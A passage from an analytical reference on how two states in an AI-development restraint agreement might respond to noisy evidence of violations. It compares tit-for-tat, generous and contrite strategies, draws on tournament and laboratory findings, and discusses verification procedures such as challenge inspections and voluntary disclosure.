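In the last row, two states that miss 70% of violations would restrain 93% of the time if both followed tit-for-tat. But each would gain 1 by cheating and expect to lose only 0.7, so they would stop following tit-for-tat and would not reach 93%. With α = 0.05, cheating becomes worthwhile once β exceeds about 0.60. LaPorte and Nowak derive a similar condition without discounting, which is that 1 − α − β must be greater than c/b, or one third here.

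The row with β = 0 shows the opposite failure. Deterrence is strong, but a chain that leaves restraint never returns to it. The first false alarm starts an echo, and a later false alarm on the other chain turns the echo into permanent mutual retaliation. With α = 0.05, permanent retaliation begins after about 30 reviews on average, or seven and a half years.

A real agreement may be closer to this row than its overall detection rate suggests. The formula uses the same β for secret cheating and for retaliation, but a state that retaliates has little reason to hide it. It may announce that it is resuming training so that its partner sees the penalty. Even if inspectors might miss 20% of secret violations, the partner would notice an announced one, so the oversights that end the echo in the worked example would disappear. However, an announcement also gives the accused state a chance to answer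 the accusation, which tit-for-tat does not take into account because it depends only on the last action.

When cheating would leave a side worse off, so would retaliating. If A had ignored its own false alarm at review 1, it could have expected 40 from then on, assuming no further errors, instead of the 21 it got from the echo. But if B knew that A ignored every alarm, B could cheat freely. The obvious compromise is to ignore some alarms, and A would then have to decide how many.

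### Grim trigger breaks down sooner

Grim trigger has no echo, because it never returns to restraint. The agreement survives only until the first false alarm on either side. With α = 0.05, both states get through a review without one with probability 0.95², or 90.25%. The first false alarm therefore comes after 1/0.0975, or about 10 reviews on average, which is a little over two and a half years. Most agreements end sooner than that, because a few last much longer and raise the average. The chance that a false alarm has occurred is 34% after the first year and passes one half by the seventh review.

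Under grim trigger, missed detections can't save the agreement. After a false alarm, B may overlook A's racing for a review or so, but A will keep racing until B notices. The absolute size of α therefore matters most, and reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01 would extend the average wait to about 50 reviews, or more than 12 years. Under tit-for-tat, the long-run share depends instead on the ratio of α to β.

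With the errors in the worked example, tit-for-tat is worth about 33 to each state, counting from the start of the agreement, and grim trigger is worth about 15. With perfect evidence, the agreement would be worth 40. Tit-for-tat is clearly better than grim trigger here, even with its echoes.

### When states take turns

So far both states have acted at the same time, once a quarter. Governments might instead take turns responding to each other. For example, A resumes training in January, B responds by resuming in February, and in March A has to decide whether to stop while B is still training.

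Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise* that one error makes two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other if they move simultaneously, but leads to a run of mutual punishment if they move alternately. With alternating moves, each move copies the one just before it, so once one side retaliates, both sides race.

The formula for p still holds, and each state still restrains 80% of the time in the worked example. But the agreement spends more time fully intact and more time fully broken. Both states restrain in 76% of pairs of consecutive moves and both race in 16%, compared with 64% and 4% when they act simultaneously. A breakdown might also be easier to recognize, though an observer would see both states racing and couldn't tell how it began.

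Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how 26 simple strategies do in the turn-taking game when players sometimes make the opposite move by mistake. Their main example has the same payoffs as the worked example, b = 3 and c = 1, and their results imply a 5% error rate and 100 moves per player. Each player scored 190 when both always tried to cooperate, 104.5 when both played tit-for-tat, and 28.1 when both played grim trigger.

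These scores fit the formula closely. Mistaken moves are equally likely in either direction, so tit-for-tat players should cooperate half the time in the long run, which would give each player 100 points. The other 4.5 points come from the early moves, before the first errors take effect.

Tit-for-tat did much better against some other strategies, scoring 178.1 against one that punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again. Its low score comes from meeting a copy of itself. This is a problem for arms agreements, because a treaty that gives both members the same right to retaliate in kind pairs tit-for-tat with itself.

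### How researchers found the weakness

Axelrod's tournaments could not have revealed the problem, because the programs always saw each other's moves correctly. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament, whose entrants were mainly recruited game theory experts and submitted 14 strategies by Neill's count. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second, whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first and could design their strategies accordingly. Tit-for-tat won both, which is good evidence that it does well against a varied field when information is perfect, but poor evidence of how it would work between two governments that rely on satellite photographs and can misread them.

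Molander's analysis followed five years later. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a new computer tournament with noise added to the game. This time tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while more generous strategies did well. Since the entrants were again varied, the result suggests that noise hurts tit-for-tat against other strategies too, not only against its own copy.

In an experiment described in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that people, too, cooperated less with a tit-for-tat partner when the partner's actions sometimes differed from what the partner had intended. A government, unlike the individuals in this experiment, can have intelligence analysts recheck the evidence before it retaliates. But it also has domestic critics who may demand a response to every apparent violation, and if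 it listens to them, it will behave much like tit-for-tat.

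## How forgiving can retaliation be before cheating pays?

A state that wants to ignore only some alarms can choose at random which apparent violations to let pass, or it can let a first one pass and retaliate after a second. Both methods shorten echoes of retaliation, but a cheater can exploit the second method much more easily.

### Forgiving at random

Under generous tit-for-tat, a state that sees an apparent violation lets it pass with a fixed probability g and otherwise retaliates. Strict tit-for-tat is the case where g = 0, and a state with g = 1 never retaliates. According to *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006), Molander proposed the idea in 1985 as a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation.

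Take the misread chip delivery again, and suppose that both states have g = 1/3. At review 1, A wrongly concludes that B has cheated. With probability 1/3, A goes on restraining at review 2 and the matter ends there. Otherwise A races at review 2. B has now seen a real violation, which it either lets pass (probability 1/3) or answers at review 3. Each retaliation therefore has only a two-thirds chance of provoking the next one. If nobody makes another error, the expected number of retaliations is

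2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2.

Under strict tit-for-tat, the same mistake leads to retaliation at every review forever.

The long-run share of restraint needs only small changes to the earlier calculation. A false alarm now turns restraint into retaliation with probability α(1 − g) per review, which is 0.033 instead of 0.05. Retaliation turns back into restraint if the other side misses it or forgives it, which has probability β + (1 − β)g, or 0.467 instead of 0.20. Each state therefore restrains at

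0.467 / (0.033 + 0.467) = 93%

of reviews, up from 80%. Both restrain at 87%, up from 64%. The agreement is worth about 38 to each state, counting from the start, compared with 33 under strict tit-for-tat and 40 with perfect evidence.

Forgiveness helps most where strict tit-for-tat does worst. If α and β are both 0.001, strict tit-for-tat leads to restraint half the time in the very long run, while g = 1/3 leads to restraint 99.8% of the time. Forgiveness also helps when states announce their retaliation, so that nobody overlooks it. Strict tit-for-tat then ends in permanent mutual retaliation, but with g = 1/3 each state shows restraint at 91% of reviews.

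### The most generosity a state can afford

In these calculations more forgiveness is always better, because they assume that nobody cheats for gain. Nowak and Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations*, worked out how far a player can go before that assumption fails. They simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and players sometimes made errors. As the philosopher Patrick Grim recounts, generous tit-for-tat eventually triumphed there, and tit-for-tat did not. Their formula for the best level of generosity is

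g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

R is the payoff when both sides restrain, and P is the payoff when both race. T is the payoff to a side that races while its partner restrains, and S is the partner's payoff. In the worked example, R = 2, P = 0, T = 3 and S = −1, so both expressions equal 2/3. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0), the answer is 1/3. When the payoffs come from a benefit b and a cost c, as they do here, the formula reduces to 1 − c/b.

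With a two-thirds chance of forgiveness, a cheater gains 1 now and faces a one-third chance of losing 3 at the next review, so it breaks even. If the chance of forgiveness were any higher, the cheater would come out ahead.

But this leaves out discounting and errors in the evidence. The extension below is this reference's own. Like the worked example, it assumes that errors are independent from one review to the next.

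Suppose B is deciding whether to cheat at one review. If B restrains, A will restrain at the next review unless it has a false alarm and doesn't forgive it, so the probability is 1 − α(1 − g). If B cheats, A will restrain only if it misses the violation or forgives it, with probability β + (1 − β)g. The difference between these is (1 − g)(1 − α − β). Since A's restraint is worth b to B and comes one review later, cheating doesn't pay as long as

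**δb(1 − g)(1 − α − β) ≥ c.**

Solving for g gives the most generosity that A can afford:

**g = 1 − c / [δb(1 − α − β)].**

With perfect evidence and no discounting, this reduces to Nowak and Sigmund's 1 − c/b. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, it varies with missed detections as follows.

| Missed-detection rate, β | Most generosity A can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 |
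| 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | None: even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter |

States with better detectors can therefore be more forgiving. A government that catches 80% of violations can overlook about half of those it catches, while one that catches half can overlook only about a fifth.

The formula uses B's values of b, c and δ, which A has to guess. If B gained 2 instead of 1 from racing at a review, the limit at β = 0.20 would fall from 0.53 to 0.06. Guesses about β may be just as bad, since inspectors don't know how many hidden sites they have missed. A sensible government would therefore stay some way below the limit. The next table keeps α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, and its last column gives the level of β at which B would start to gain from cheating.

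| Generosity, g | Each side restrains | Both restrain | Expected loss from cheating once (gain: 1) | Cheating pays if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 64% | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 86% | 74% | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 93% | 87% | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 96% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 98% | 96% | 0.7 | 0 (cheating always pays) |

The percentages in the last row would never occur, because both states would be better off cheating. Raising forgiveness from zero to one third increases the share of reviews at which both restrain by 23 percentage points. Raising it to one half adds only another five. At that level, a government that believed β was 0.20 when it was really 0.30 would have made cheating profitable without knowing it. One third looks like the better choice here, although a different b/c would change that.

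When one side is more forgiving, the other side also loses less by punishing. If A retaliates at one review, it gains 1 but can expect B to retaliate in turn. If B is strict, that response takes about 2.1 from A, leaving it worse off by 1.1. If B forgives a third of violations, A's expected loss from the response falls to 1.4, leaving it worse off by only 0.4. A threat that hurts the punisher isn't very believable, so B might bet that A will back down. At the limit, where B forgives just enough that A's expected loss equals its gain, punishing leaves A no worse off. This is one reason theorists like that value, though it leaves no margin for error.

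### Forgiving the first offense

It would be odd for a government to let a random number decide whether to answer a treaty violation. Tit-for-two-tats avoids this because a state that follows it restrains its AI development unless the other side appeared to race at both of the last two reviews.

Under this rule, a single false alarm has no effect. The chance of two in a row is 0.05², or one in 400, and two compliant states that both followed the rule would each restrain at more than 99% of reviews. Random generosity does not do as well at any level low enough to deter cheating. But the advantage shrinks if false alarms tend to repeat. If half of them recur at the next review, because the same chip delivery still looks suspicious, the chance of two in a row rises to 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 40.

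The more serious problem is that B can work out in advance which violations A will forgive. Suppose the evidence is perfect and B races at every other review:

| Review | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Violations in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restrains | races | −1, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | restrains | restrains | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 3 | restrains | races | −1, 3 | 1 |
| 4 | restrains | restrains | 2, 2 | 0 |

A sees every violation but never retaliates. B averages 2.5 per review, more than the 2 it would get by complying, and A averages 0.5. Discounted over the life of the agreement, B's payoffs total about 50 and A's about 9, compared with 40 each under mutual restraint.

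Errors in the evidence do little to protect A. To see two violations in a row, A has to detect a real one and mistake B's restraint in an adjacent review for another, which happens in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of reviews. B still averages about 2.4.

An AI developer could plausibly keep to such a schedule. The 100-megawatt site discussed earlier could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 41 days, well within one quarter, and its operators could spend the next quarter studying the result. A computer program has already used a similar schedule. Au and Nau recall that in Axelrod's second tournament, tit-for-two-tats lost to TESTER, a strategy that may defect on every other move.

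Under generous tit-for-tat, B can't time its cheating to A's forgiveness because it can't tell which violations A will overlook. If A announced that it would ignore every third alarm, B would cheat when the third one was due. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports that, more generally, imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between cooperating well and being hard to exploit.

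A could do better by counting alarms over a longer period. B's alternating scheme sets off an alarm at about 43% of reviews, while a compliant partner sets one off at 5%. If A retaliated after three alarms in eight reviews, it would wrongly punish a compliant partner in 0.6% of eight-review periods and catch the alternating cheater in 85% of them. But eight reviews take two years. A cheater who knew the rule could also stay just below three alarms, so the rule would make cheating rarer but wouldn't prevent it.

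### Separating accidents from changed intentions

Au and Nau made further use of past behavior in a program called the Derived Belief Strategy, which tries to infer whether a surprising move was an accident. The program starts by assuming that its partner plays tit-for-tat, then revises that assumption during the game. When the partner has behaved consistently in some situation, for example by always cooperating after mutual cooperation, the program treats that behavior as a rule. After a single breach, it keeps the rule while it checks the next few moves. If the odd behavior stops, the program treats the breach as noise. If the behavior continues, the program infers that the partner has changed its policy and plans its own moves accordingly.

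Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 competition among 165 programs, in which every move had a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. These were errors of execution, so the wrong move counted for the payoffs, and neither player could tell whether the other's move was intended (Au and Nau, 2006, *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*). In the paper's example, even the player whose move went wrong is unaware of it, much as a government may not know what one of its companies has done.

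Seven of the nine versions finished in the top ten, and the best came third with an average score of 408. Each contestant could enter up to 20 programs, and the top two programs were each the "master" of a team whose other members deliberately lost to it. The two teams averaged only 380 and 352. Tit-for-two-tats finished 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd.

The scores were closer than the rankings suggest. The program in 25th place scored 390, only 4% less than the best version of Au and Nau's program. Their approach depends on partners who behave predictably, as most of the competing programs did. A government whose leaders change, or whose chip purchases swing with the market, would be harder to model. And while the program waits to see whether a breach continues, it doesn't respond to a real change of policy. Au and Nau accept this delay because they found it hard to rebuild cooperation once both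 sides had started defecting.

A restraint agreement could make this kind of inference easier. If each government published its usual pattern of purchases and training runs in advance, the other could compare an unusual delivery with years of ordinary ones.

### Tournaments with noise

Only a few of the tournament results concern errors of perception, such as misreading a chip delivery. Au and Nau mention a rerun of Axelrod's first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception, which tit-for-tat still won. In a version of the second tournament that Donninger published in 1986, the chance was 10% and tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21. Bendor and colleagues' noisy tournament probably belongs with these, since they describe noise as a monitoring problem. The "generous" strategies that succeeded in it were those that cooperated more than their partners did, a broader group than generous tit-for-tat.

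In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulated populations and mathematical analysis to study errors of execution. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players that had. Governments that negotiated an agreement knowing their instruments were imperfect would presumably count as adapted, so the finding in favor of generosity may apply less to them.

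Wu and Axelrod also tested Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. After one accident, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperating, faster than two tit-for-tat players would. But Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust. It would also be a strange policy for a state, because the state would resume restraint just after both sides had raced, even if the other side showed no sign of stopping.

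Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 code to run again for all 63 programs (the 62 entries and a random player). Without noise, tit-for-tat won 63% of 25,000 reruns. When they reversed 1% of the moves, again an error of execution, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. One program that overtook it was Otto Borufsen's, which had come third in 1980. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for escaping from mutual defection and from the alternating retaliation that noise can cause, even though the 1980 tournament had no noise.

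Knight and colleagues' other findings, though, seem at first to count against generosity. The winner of the noisy rerun cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, and they conclude that strategies did better if they cooperated less than their partners, the opposite of what Bendor and colleagues had found.

The two tournaments had different entrants, which probably explains much of this. Knight and colleagues say their test isn't entirely fair, because many of the original programmers would have added some way to correct errors if the rules had included noise. Some of those programs are easy to exploit, and a strategy can rise in the rankings by exploiting them. Generous tit-for-tat wasn't among the 63 programs either. A state in a restraint agreement has one partner, not 62, so it gains little from knowing how to beat the weakest players. It needs to know how well a rule works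 when both sides follow it and whether the rule gives either side a reason to cheat, and tournament rankings are little help with either question.

Newer strategies are often trained. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used evolutionary and related methods to train programs against more than 170 opponents. All the trained programs won standard tournaments against these opponents. In noisy tournaments, the trained programs and one human-designed program did best. Knight and colleagues later ran 272 strategies, including trained ones, with 1% and 5% of moves reversed. The highest-placed program from 1980 came fifth at 1% and third at 5%. The trained players are small networks and decision tables rather than language models, so these results don't show how today's AI agents would advise a government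 to respond to a doubtful signal.

### Experiments with people

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money in a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players were told when these errors of execution changed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

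Players were much more forgiving when errors were possible. In games where cooperation was worth four times its cost, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42% of cases when errors were impossible, 77% when the error rate was 1/16, and 66% when it was 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. Players who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more lenient in the main game. Fudenberg and colleagues take this to mean that leniency was mostly strategic. If so, the result is easier to apply to governments, which aren't expected to be kind to their rivals.

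They also estimated which strategies people were using and calculated what each strategy would earn, on average, against that mix of players:

| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 3.7 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 13.3 | 28.1 |

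When the benefits of cooperation were low, players who never cooperated did best and forgiving players earned much less, but at the higher ratios this reversed. The worked example has b/c = 3, which falls between the last two columns. In those columns, both versions of tit-for-tat do far better than grim trigger. The gap between strict tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats is only about 2% even at b/c = 4, so the experiment is much stronger evidence against permanent punishment than for any particular amount of forgiveness.

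The affordable-generosity formula fits these results fairly well. With errors of 1/8 in both directions and δ = 7/8, cheating once against strict tit-for-tat lowers the cheater's expected later payoff by 0.875 × 0.75 × b, or about 0.66b. At b/c = 1.5 this loss is 0.98c, just too little to deter cheating. At the higher ratios it is more than enough, so retaliation can be somewhat forgiving and still deter. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise found that a player facing tit-for-tat does better by never cooperating at b/c = 1.5 and by always cooperating at the higher ratios, since punishing an accident also hurts the punisher. People cooperated in 32% of rounds at 1.5 and in 49% to 61% at the higher ratios.

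Tit-for-two-tats was one of the most popular strategies at b/c = 4, with an estimated share of 20%. Fudenberg and colleagues confirmed that a player can exploit it by defecting every other round, but the estimated share of players who did so never exceeded 1%. That is reassuring about people who play for 90 minutes in games of about eight rounds, but an intelligence service with years to study its rival's habits might well notice the opportunity they missed.

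Few players seem to have forgiven at random. When Fudenberg and colleagues added generous tit-for-tat to their estimates, most of the leniency still came from strategies based on several previous rounds. People apparently prefer to count offenses, even though this makes their forgiveness predictable.

Van Lange and colleagues tested a strategy that is slightly generous each round instead of fully generous occasionally. Each player could give a partner between 0 and 10 coins per round, and every coin was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. The partner was really a computer, which returned exactly what it had last received for some players and one coin more for others. In the noisy versions, gifts arrived two coins short in 8 of the 53 rounds, and only the giver knew about the shortfall. They count this as a mixture of both kinds of error, but it was closer to an error of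 execution because the coins really failed to arrive.

The 184 players in the analysis gave the strict partner an average of 7.6 coins without noise and between 4.6 and 5.5 with it. They gave the generous partner 6.8 coins without noise and between 6.3 and 6.8 with it. The generous partner's one extra coin almost completely removed the effect of the noise. Players also judged the strict partner less kindly when there was noise, although it was only matching what it received. Without noise, the difference between the two partners was not statistically significant, so generosity had no clear benefit when there were no errors to correct.

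A state could reduce every retaliation by a third instead of skipping a third of them at random. If payoffs rise in proportion to the amount of racing, the expected deterrent is the same as with g = 1/3. Each reply in an echo is then two thirds the size of the one before, so the echo fades without relying on chance. For example, a state that believed its partner had exceeded the training limit might raise its own limit part of the way and explain why. This works only if the partner can see that the response is partial. It also requires violations that come in degrees, but a training run two thirds the size of one that produces a dangerous model may also be dangerous.

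## Can an accused state clear itself or make amends?

A state that plays generous tit-for-tat forgives the guilty as often as the innocent, because it makes no attempt to tell them apart. The accused state usually knows more about what happened. It can try to prove that it complied or, if it broke the terms by accident, admit this and accept the consequences.

### Losing and regaining good standing

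The economist Robert Sugden described contrite tit-for-tat in 1986. Both sides start in good standing. A side that races falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and raced to punish a partner that wasn't. A side in bad standing regains good standing by restraining once. A state following this strategy restrains at every review unless it is in good standing and the other side is in bad standing.

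Suppose that one of B's laboratories exceeds the training limit by accident at review 1, and that both governments know it.

| Review | Standing at the start (A, B) | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good, good | restrains | breaks the limit by accident | −1, 3 |
| 2 | good, bad | races, as punishment | restrains | 3, −1 |
| 3 | good, good | restrains | restrains | 2, 2 |

B knows it was at fault, so it doesn't retaliate when A punishes it, and the dispute is over by review 3. Before discounting, each side has received 2 over the first two reviews instead of 4. Under strict tit-for-tat, the same accident would have started an endless cycle of retaliation and reduced each side's payoff by about 20.

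B would be worse off overall if it raced at review 2 as well. It would get 0 instead of −1, but it would still be in bad standing and would face the same punishment at review 3, when it could have had 2. It would gain 1 now and lose 3 later. A also has a good reason to carry out the punishment, since it gets 3 instead of 2 and B won't retaliate. Under strict tit-for-tat, punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off. Herrera and Kydd (2023) point out in *Don’t Look Back in Anger* that contrite tit-for-tat is a subgame perfect equilibrium with itself, which strict tit-for-tat is not. This means that neither side can gain by departing from contrite tit-for-tat at any point, even just after an accident.

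Under contrition, A doesn't have to decide whether B's breach was an accident. A deliberate cheater gains 1 and then loses 3 at the next review, just as it would under strict tit-for-tat, so it gains nothing from a false excuse. This is useful because excuses are hard to check. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed an outdated map, apologized and later paid compensation, but the Chinese government never accepted the explanation. Both governments agreed that the bombs were American, however, and contrition requires agreement only on who committed the breach.

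Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, simulated populations in which new strategies kept appearing and players occasionally made the wrong move by accident. They started 100 runs with only players who always defected. When the temptation to defect was high, 79 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it, and when it was low, 71 did.

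They also point out that no record of recent moves, however long, can replace standing. If two states have been taking turns racing for longer than the record covers, the record looks the same whichever state started it. Governments using contrite tit-for-tat would need to write down who was at fault when the dispute began.

### Why an innocent state won't apologize

Now suppose that B complied at review 1 and A misread a chip delivery.

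| Review | A | B | Who A thinks is in bad standing | Who B thinks is in bad standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restrains | restrains | nobody | nobody |
| 2 | races | restrains | B | nobody |
| 3 | restrains | races | nobody | A |
| 4 | races | restrains | B | nobody |

At review 2, A believes it is punishing a violation. B knows it complied, so it sees an unprovoked breach and punishes A at review 3. A considers its own racing justified, so it sees B's punishment as a second offense. Each state believes throughout that it has followed the rules. Boerlijst and colleagues trace the same sequence and find that each player's average payoff after the mistake is midway between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited, which is 1 in the worked example.

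If the only errors are errors of perception, contrite tit-for-tat is the same as strict tit-for-tat. A state that makes no accidental moves races only to punish, so it always considers itself in good standing. It therefore races after an apparent violation and restrains otherwise, as strict tit-for-tat prescribes. The earlier figures still apply. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, each state restrains at 80% of reviews and both restrain at 64%.

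An accident that the government doesn't know about causes the same trouble. If B's laboratory hides its overrun from B's officials, the officials will take A's punishment for aggression. Contrition works only if a government can find out what its companies have done.

The favorable results for contrite tit-for-tat come mostly from studies of execution errors. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared negative noise, which turns cooperation into defection, with positive noise, which turns defection into cooperation. He found that negative noise sets off cycles of retaliation among easily provoked strategies, though generosity and contrition can moderate these cycles. Positive noise helps forgiving strategies escape them but also exposes those strategies to exploitation. Contrite tit-for-tat was generally among the best performers. But Herrera and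 Kydd classify his errors as ones that both players recognize afterwards, so his results provide little evidence about false alarms.

Herrera and Kydd included both kinds of error in their own tournament. Each act of cooperation had a 10% chance of turning into a defection and a 10% chance of looking like one to the other player. On a scale where constant mutual cooperation scores 5 and constant mutual defection scores 2, a pair of contrite players averaged 2.17. A pair using grim trigger averaged 2.03, so contrition was hardly better than never forgiving. The test was harsh because players never mistook a defection for cooperation, and such oversights end an echo under tit-for-tat. The test may still be a fair model of states that announce their retaliation.

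### Ending a dispute without agreeing who started it

Herrera and Kydd suggest that states should sometimes give up on settling who was to blame. In their strategy, also called Don't Look Back in Anger, a player punishes a single apparent violation unless it has just gained from a one-sided defection of its own. (It also returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection.)

After the misread delivery, A races at review 2 and B races at review 3. A does not retaliate because it has just raced itself, and both restrain at review 4. The false alarm lowers each side's payoff by 2 before discounting, as much as an accident does under contrite tit-for-tat, and neither side has to apologize. Pairs using this strategy averaged 3.89 in the tournament, the highest score of any strategy against itself.

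The drawback is that a player keeps trying to restore cooperation with opponents that will not reciprocate. Against an opponent that always defected, Don't Look Back in Anger scored 1.67 and the opponent scored 3.18. Tit-for-two-tats soon stopped cooperating with the same opponent, which then scored only 2.03.

Boerlijst and colleagues offer another strategy, Prudent Pavlov, which recovers from errors of both execution and perception. After a false alarm, A would race alone for one review period and both states would race for the next two before returning to restraint, so one misread delivery would lead to nine months of racing. Prudent Pavlov also cooperates in every third round with an opponent that never cooperates.

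Governments sometimes resume cooperation without agreeing about the past. Herrera and Kydd's example is the United States and China after the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The two governments never agreed about who had acted wrongly, but they returned to cooperation after punishing each other for a limited period. They had years to do this, and two states in an AI restraint agreement might not.

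### Agreeing on the facts

Contrite tit-for-tat would work again if both sides accepted the same account of what happened at review 1, because both would know whether B was in bad standing. If B had complied, A would have nothing to punish, and A would itself accept punishment if it had already raced.

A shouldn't decide alone whether B broke the agreement, even if A is honest. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a state gets 3 by punishing a partner that accepts the punishment and only 2 by restraining, so it gains 1 whenever it finds its partner guilty. An innocent B might accept one undeserved punishment, because losing 3 is much better than losing 20 in an echo. But if A learned that B would always do this, A could invent a violation whenever it wanted to race for a quarter.

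Asking B about the evidence would help even if B's answer didn't convince A. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes misperception, which comes from observing an opponent's actions imperfectly, from misunderstanding, which concerns what each side believes about the other's beliefs. A private false alarm causes both. When A asks about the chip delivery, B learns what A suspects, so if A then punishes B by mistake, B can recognize the mistake.

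Suppose that B manages to clear itself after four out of five false alarms, while a real cheater talks its way out of one true alarm in ten. In the worked example, the effective α falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If states admit to retaliation, and retaliation still goes unnoticed a fifth of the time, each state restrains at

0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20) = 95%

of reviews, and both restrain at 91%. A cheater now escapes punishment with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, so cheating once has an expected cost of (0.99 − 0.28) × 3 × 0.95, or about 2.0. Forgiving half of all apparent violations at random leads to almost the same amount of restraint, but the expected cost of cheating is then only 1.1. Clarification does better because it mostly helps states that complied. The success rates here are invented, and if cheaters could clear themselves as easily as compliers, the advantage would disappear.

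Delay is more dangerous. Suppose A always detects a violation but waits for an inquiry before responding, and B races at reviews 1, 2 and 3 while answering questions slowly. B gains 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85. If A then punishes B for a single review, B loses 3 × 0.95³ = 2.57, so B gains more than it loses by cheating, even with perfect detection. An agreement could prevent this by setting a deadline for answers or by lengthening the punishment when the breach continues during the inquiry.

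### What each procedure costs

Arms control agreements have used several procedures that let an accused state clear itself or make amends. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets time limits for two of them.

| Procedure | What a state reveals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | As much as its officials choose to tell | Days if a channel is open, months if the question waits for a scheduled meeting |
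| Clarification request | The accused hands over records; the accuser reveals what it has noticed | Up to 10 days for an answer under the convention |
| Challenge inspection | The accused opens a site to inspectors | About 8 days from the inspectors' arrival to the end of the visit, then up to 30 more for a final report |
| Voluntary disclosure | An accident that its partner might have missed, perhaps with technical details | As soon as the government knows |

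**Consultation** is the least demanding option, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. It works only while both sides are willing to talk. Since 1998 the American and Chinese militaries have had an agreement to consult about encounters at sea and in the air. Their officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China suspended these meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Two states with quarterly reviews would have had to make six or seven decisions during that gap. A restraint agreement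 could require the channel to stay open during other disputes, although a government angry enough to close it might ignore that clause.

The more specific a clarification request is, the more it gives away. If state A asks state B about one unmarked building, B learns that A has been watching it. A could hide its interest by asking about ten buildings at once, but B would then have to open ten sets of records. B also risks revealing too much, since the logs that prove its innocence may show how it trains its models.

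**A challenge inspection** provides the most direct evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside the site's perimeter, and the inspection can then last 84 hours. The accused can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Chemical inspectors can still take samples from the walls and drains, but AI inspectors need to examine the computers. During the 108-hour delay, an operator could also stop a training run and carry away a copy of the model on a small drive. Inspectors would therefore need records sealed before the accusation, such as the chip-hour accounts discussed earlier. The operator couldn't invent several weeks of honest work that matched those records.

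The convention also allows its 41-member executive council to block a frivolous request by a three-quarters vote, which discourages accusations made in bad faith. An agreement between two states has no such council, so the two states would have to appoint a neutral panel or use verification technology they both trust.

**Voluntary disclosure** depends on how A treats a state that confesses. A catches B's accident with probability 0.80 if B keeps quiet and with certainty if B reports it, so B is better off reporting only if A gives it less than 80% of the usual punishment. But the discount can't be too large, because a deliberate cheater could race for a quarter and then confess. The full punishment lowers B's payoff by 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, and racing raises it by 1, so the reduced punishment must be at least 35% of the full one.

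Any level between 35% and 80% would encourage honesty without rewarding cheating. If A missed more than about 65% of violations, no discount would do both. A government that expected to be found out eventually would have another reason to confess, especially if the agreement punished concealment more severely than the breach itself.

### Exceeded limits and misread data centers

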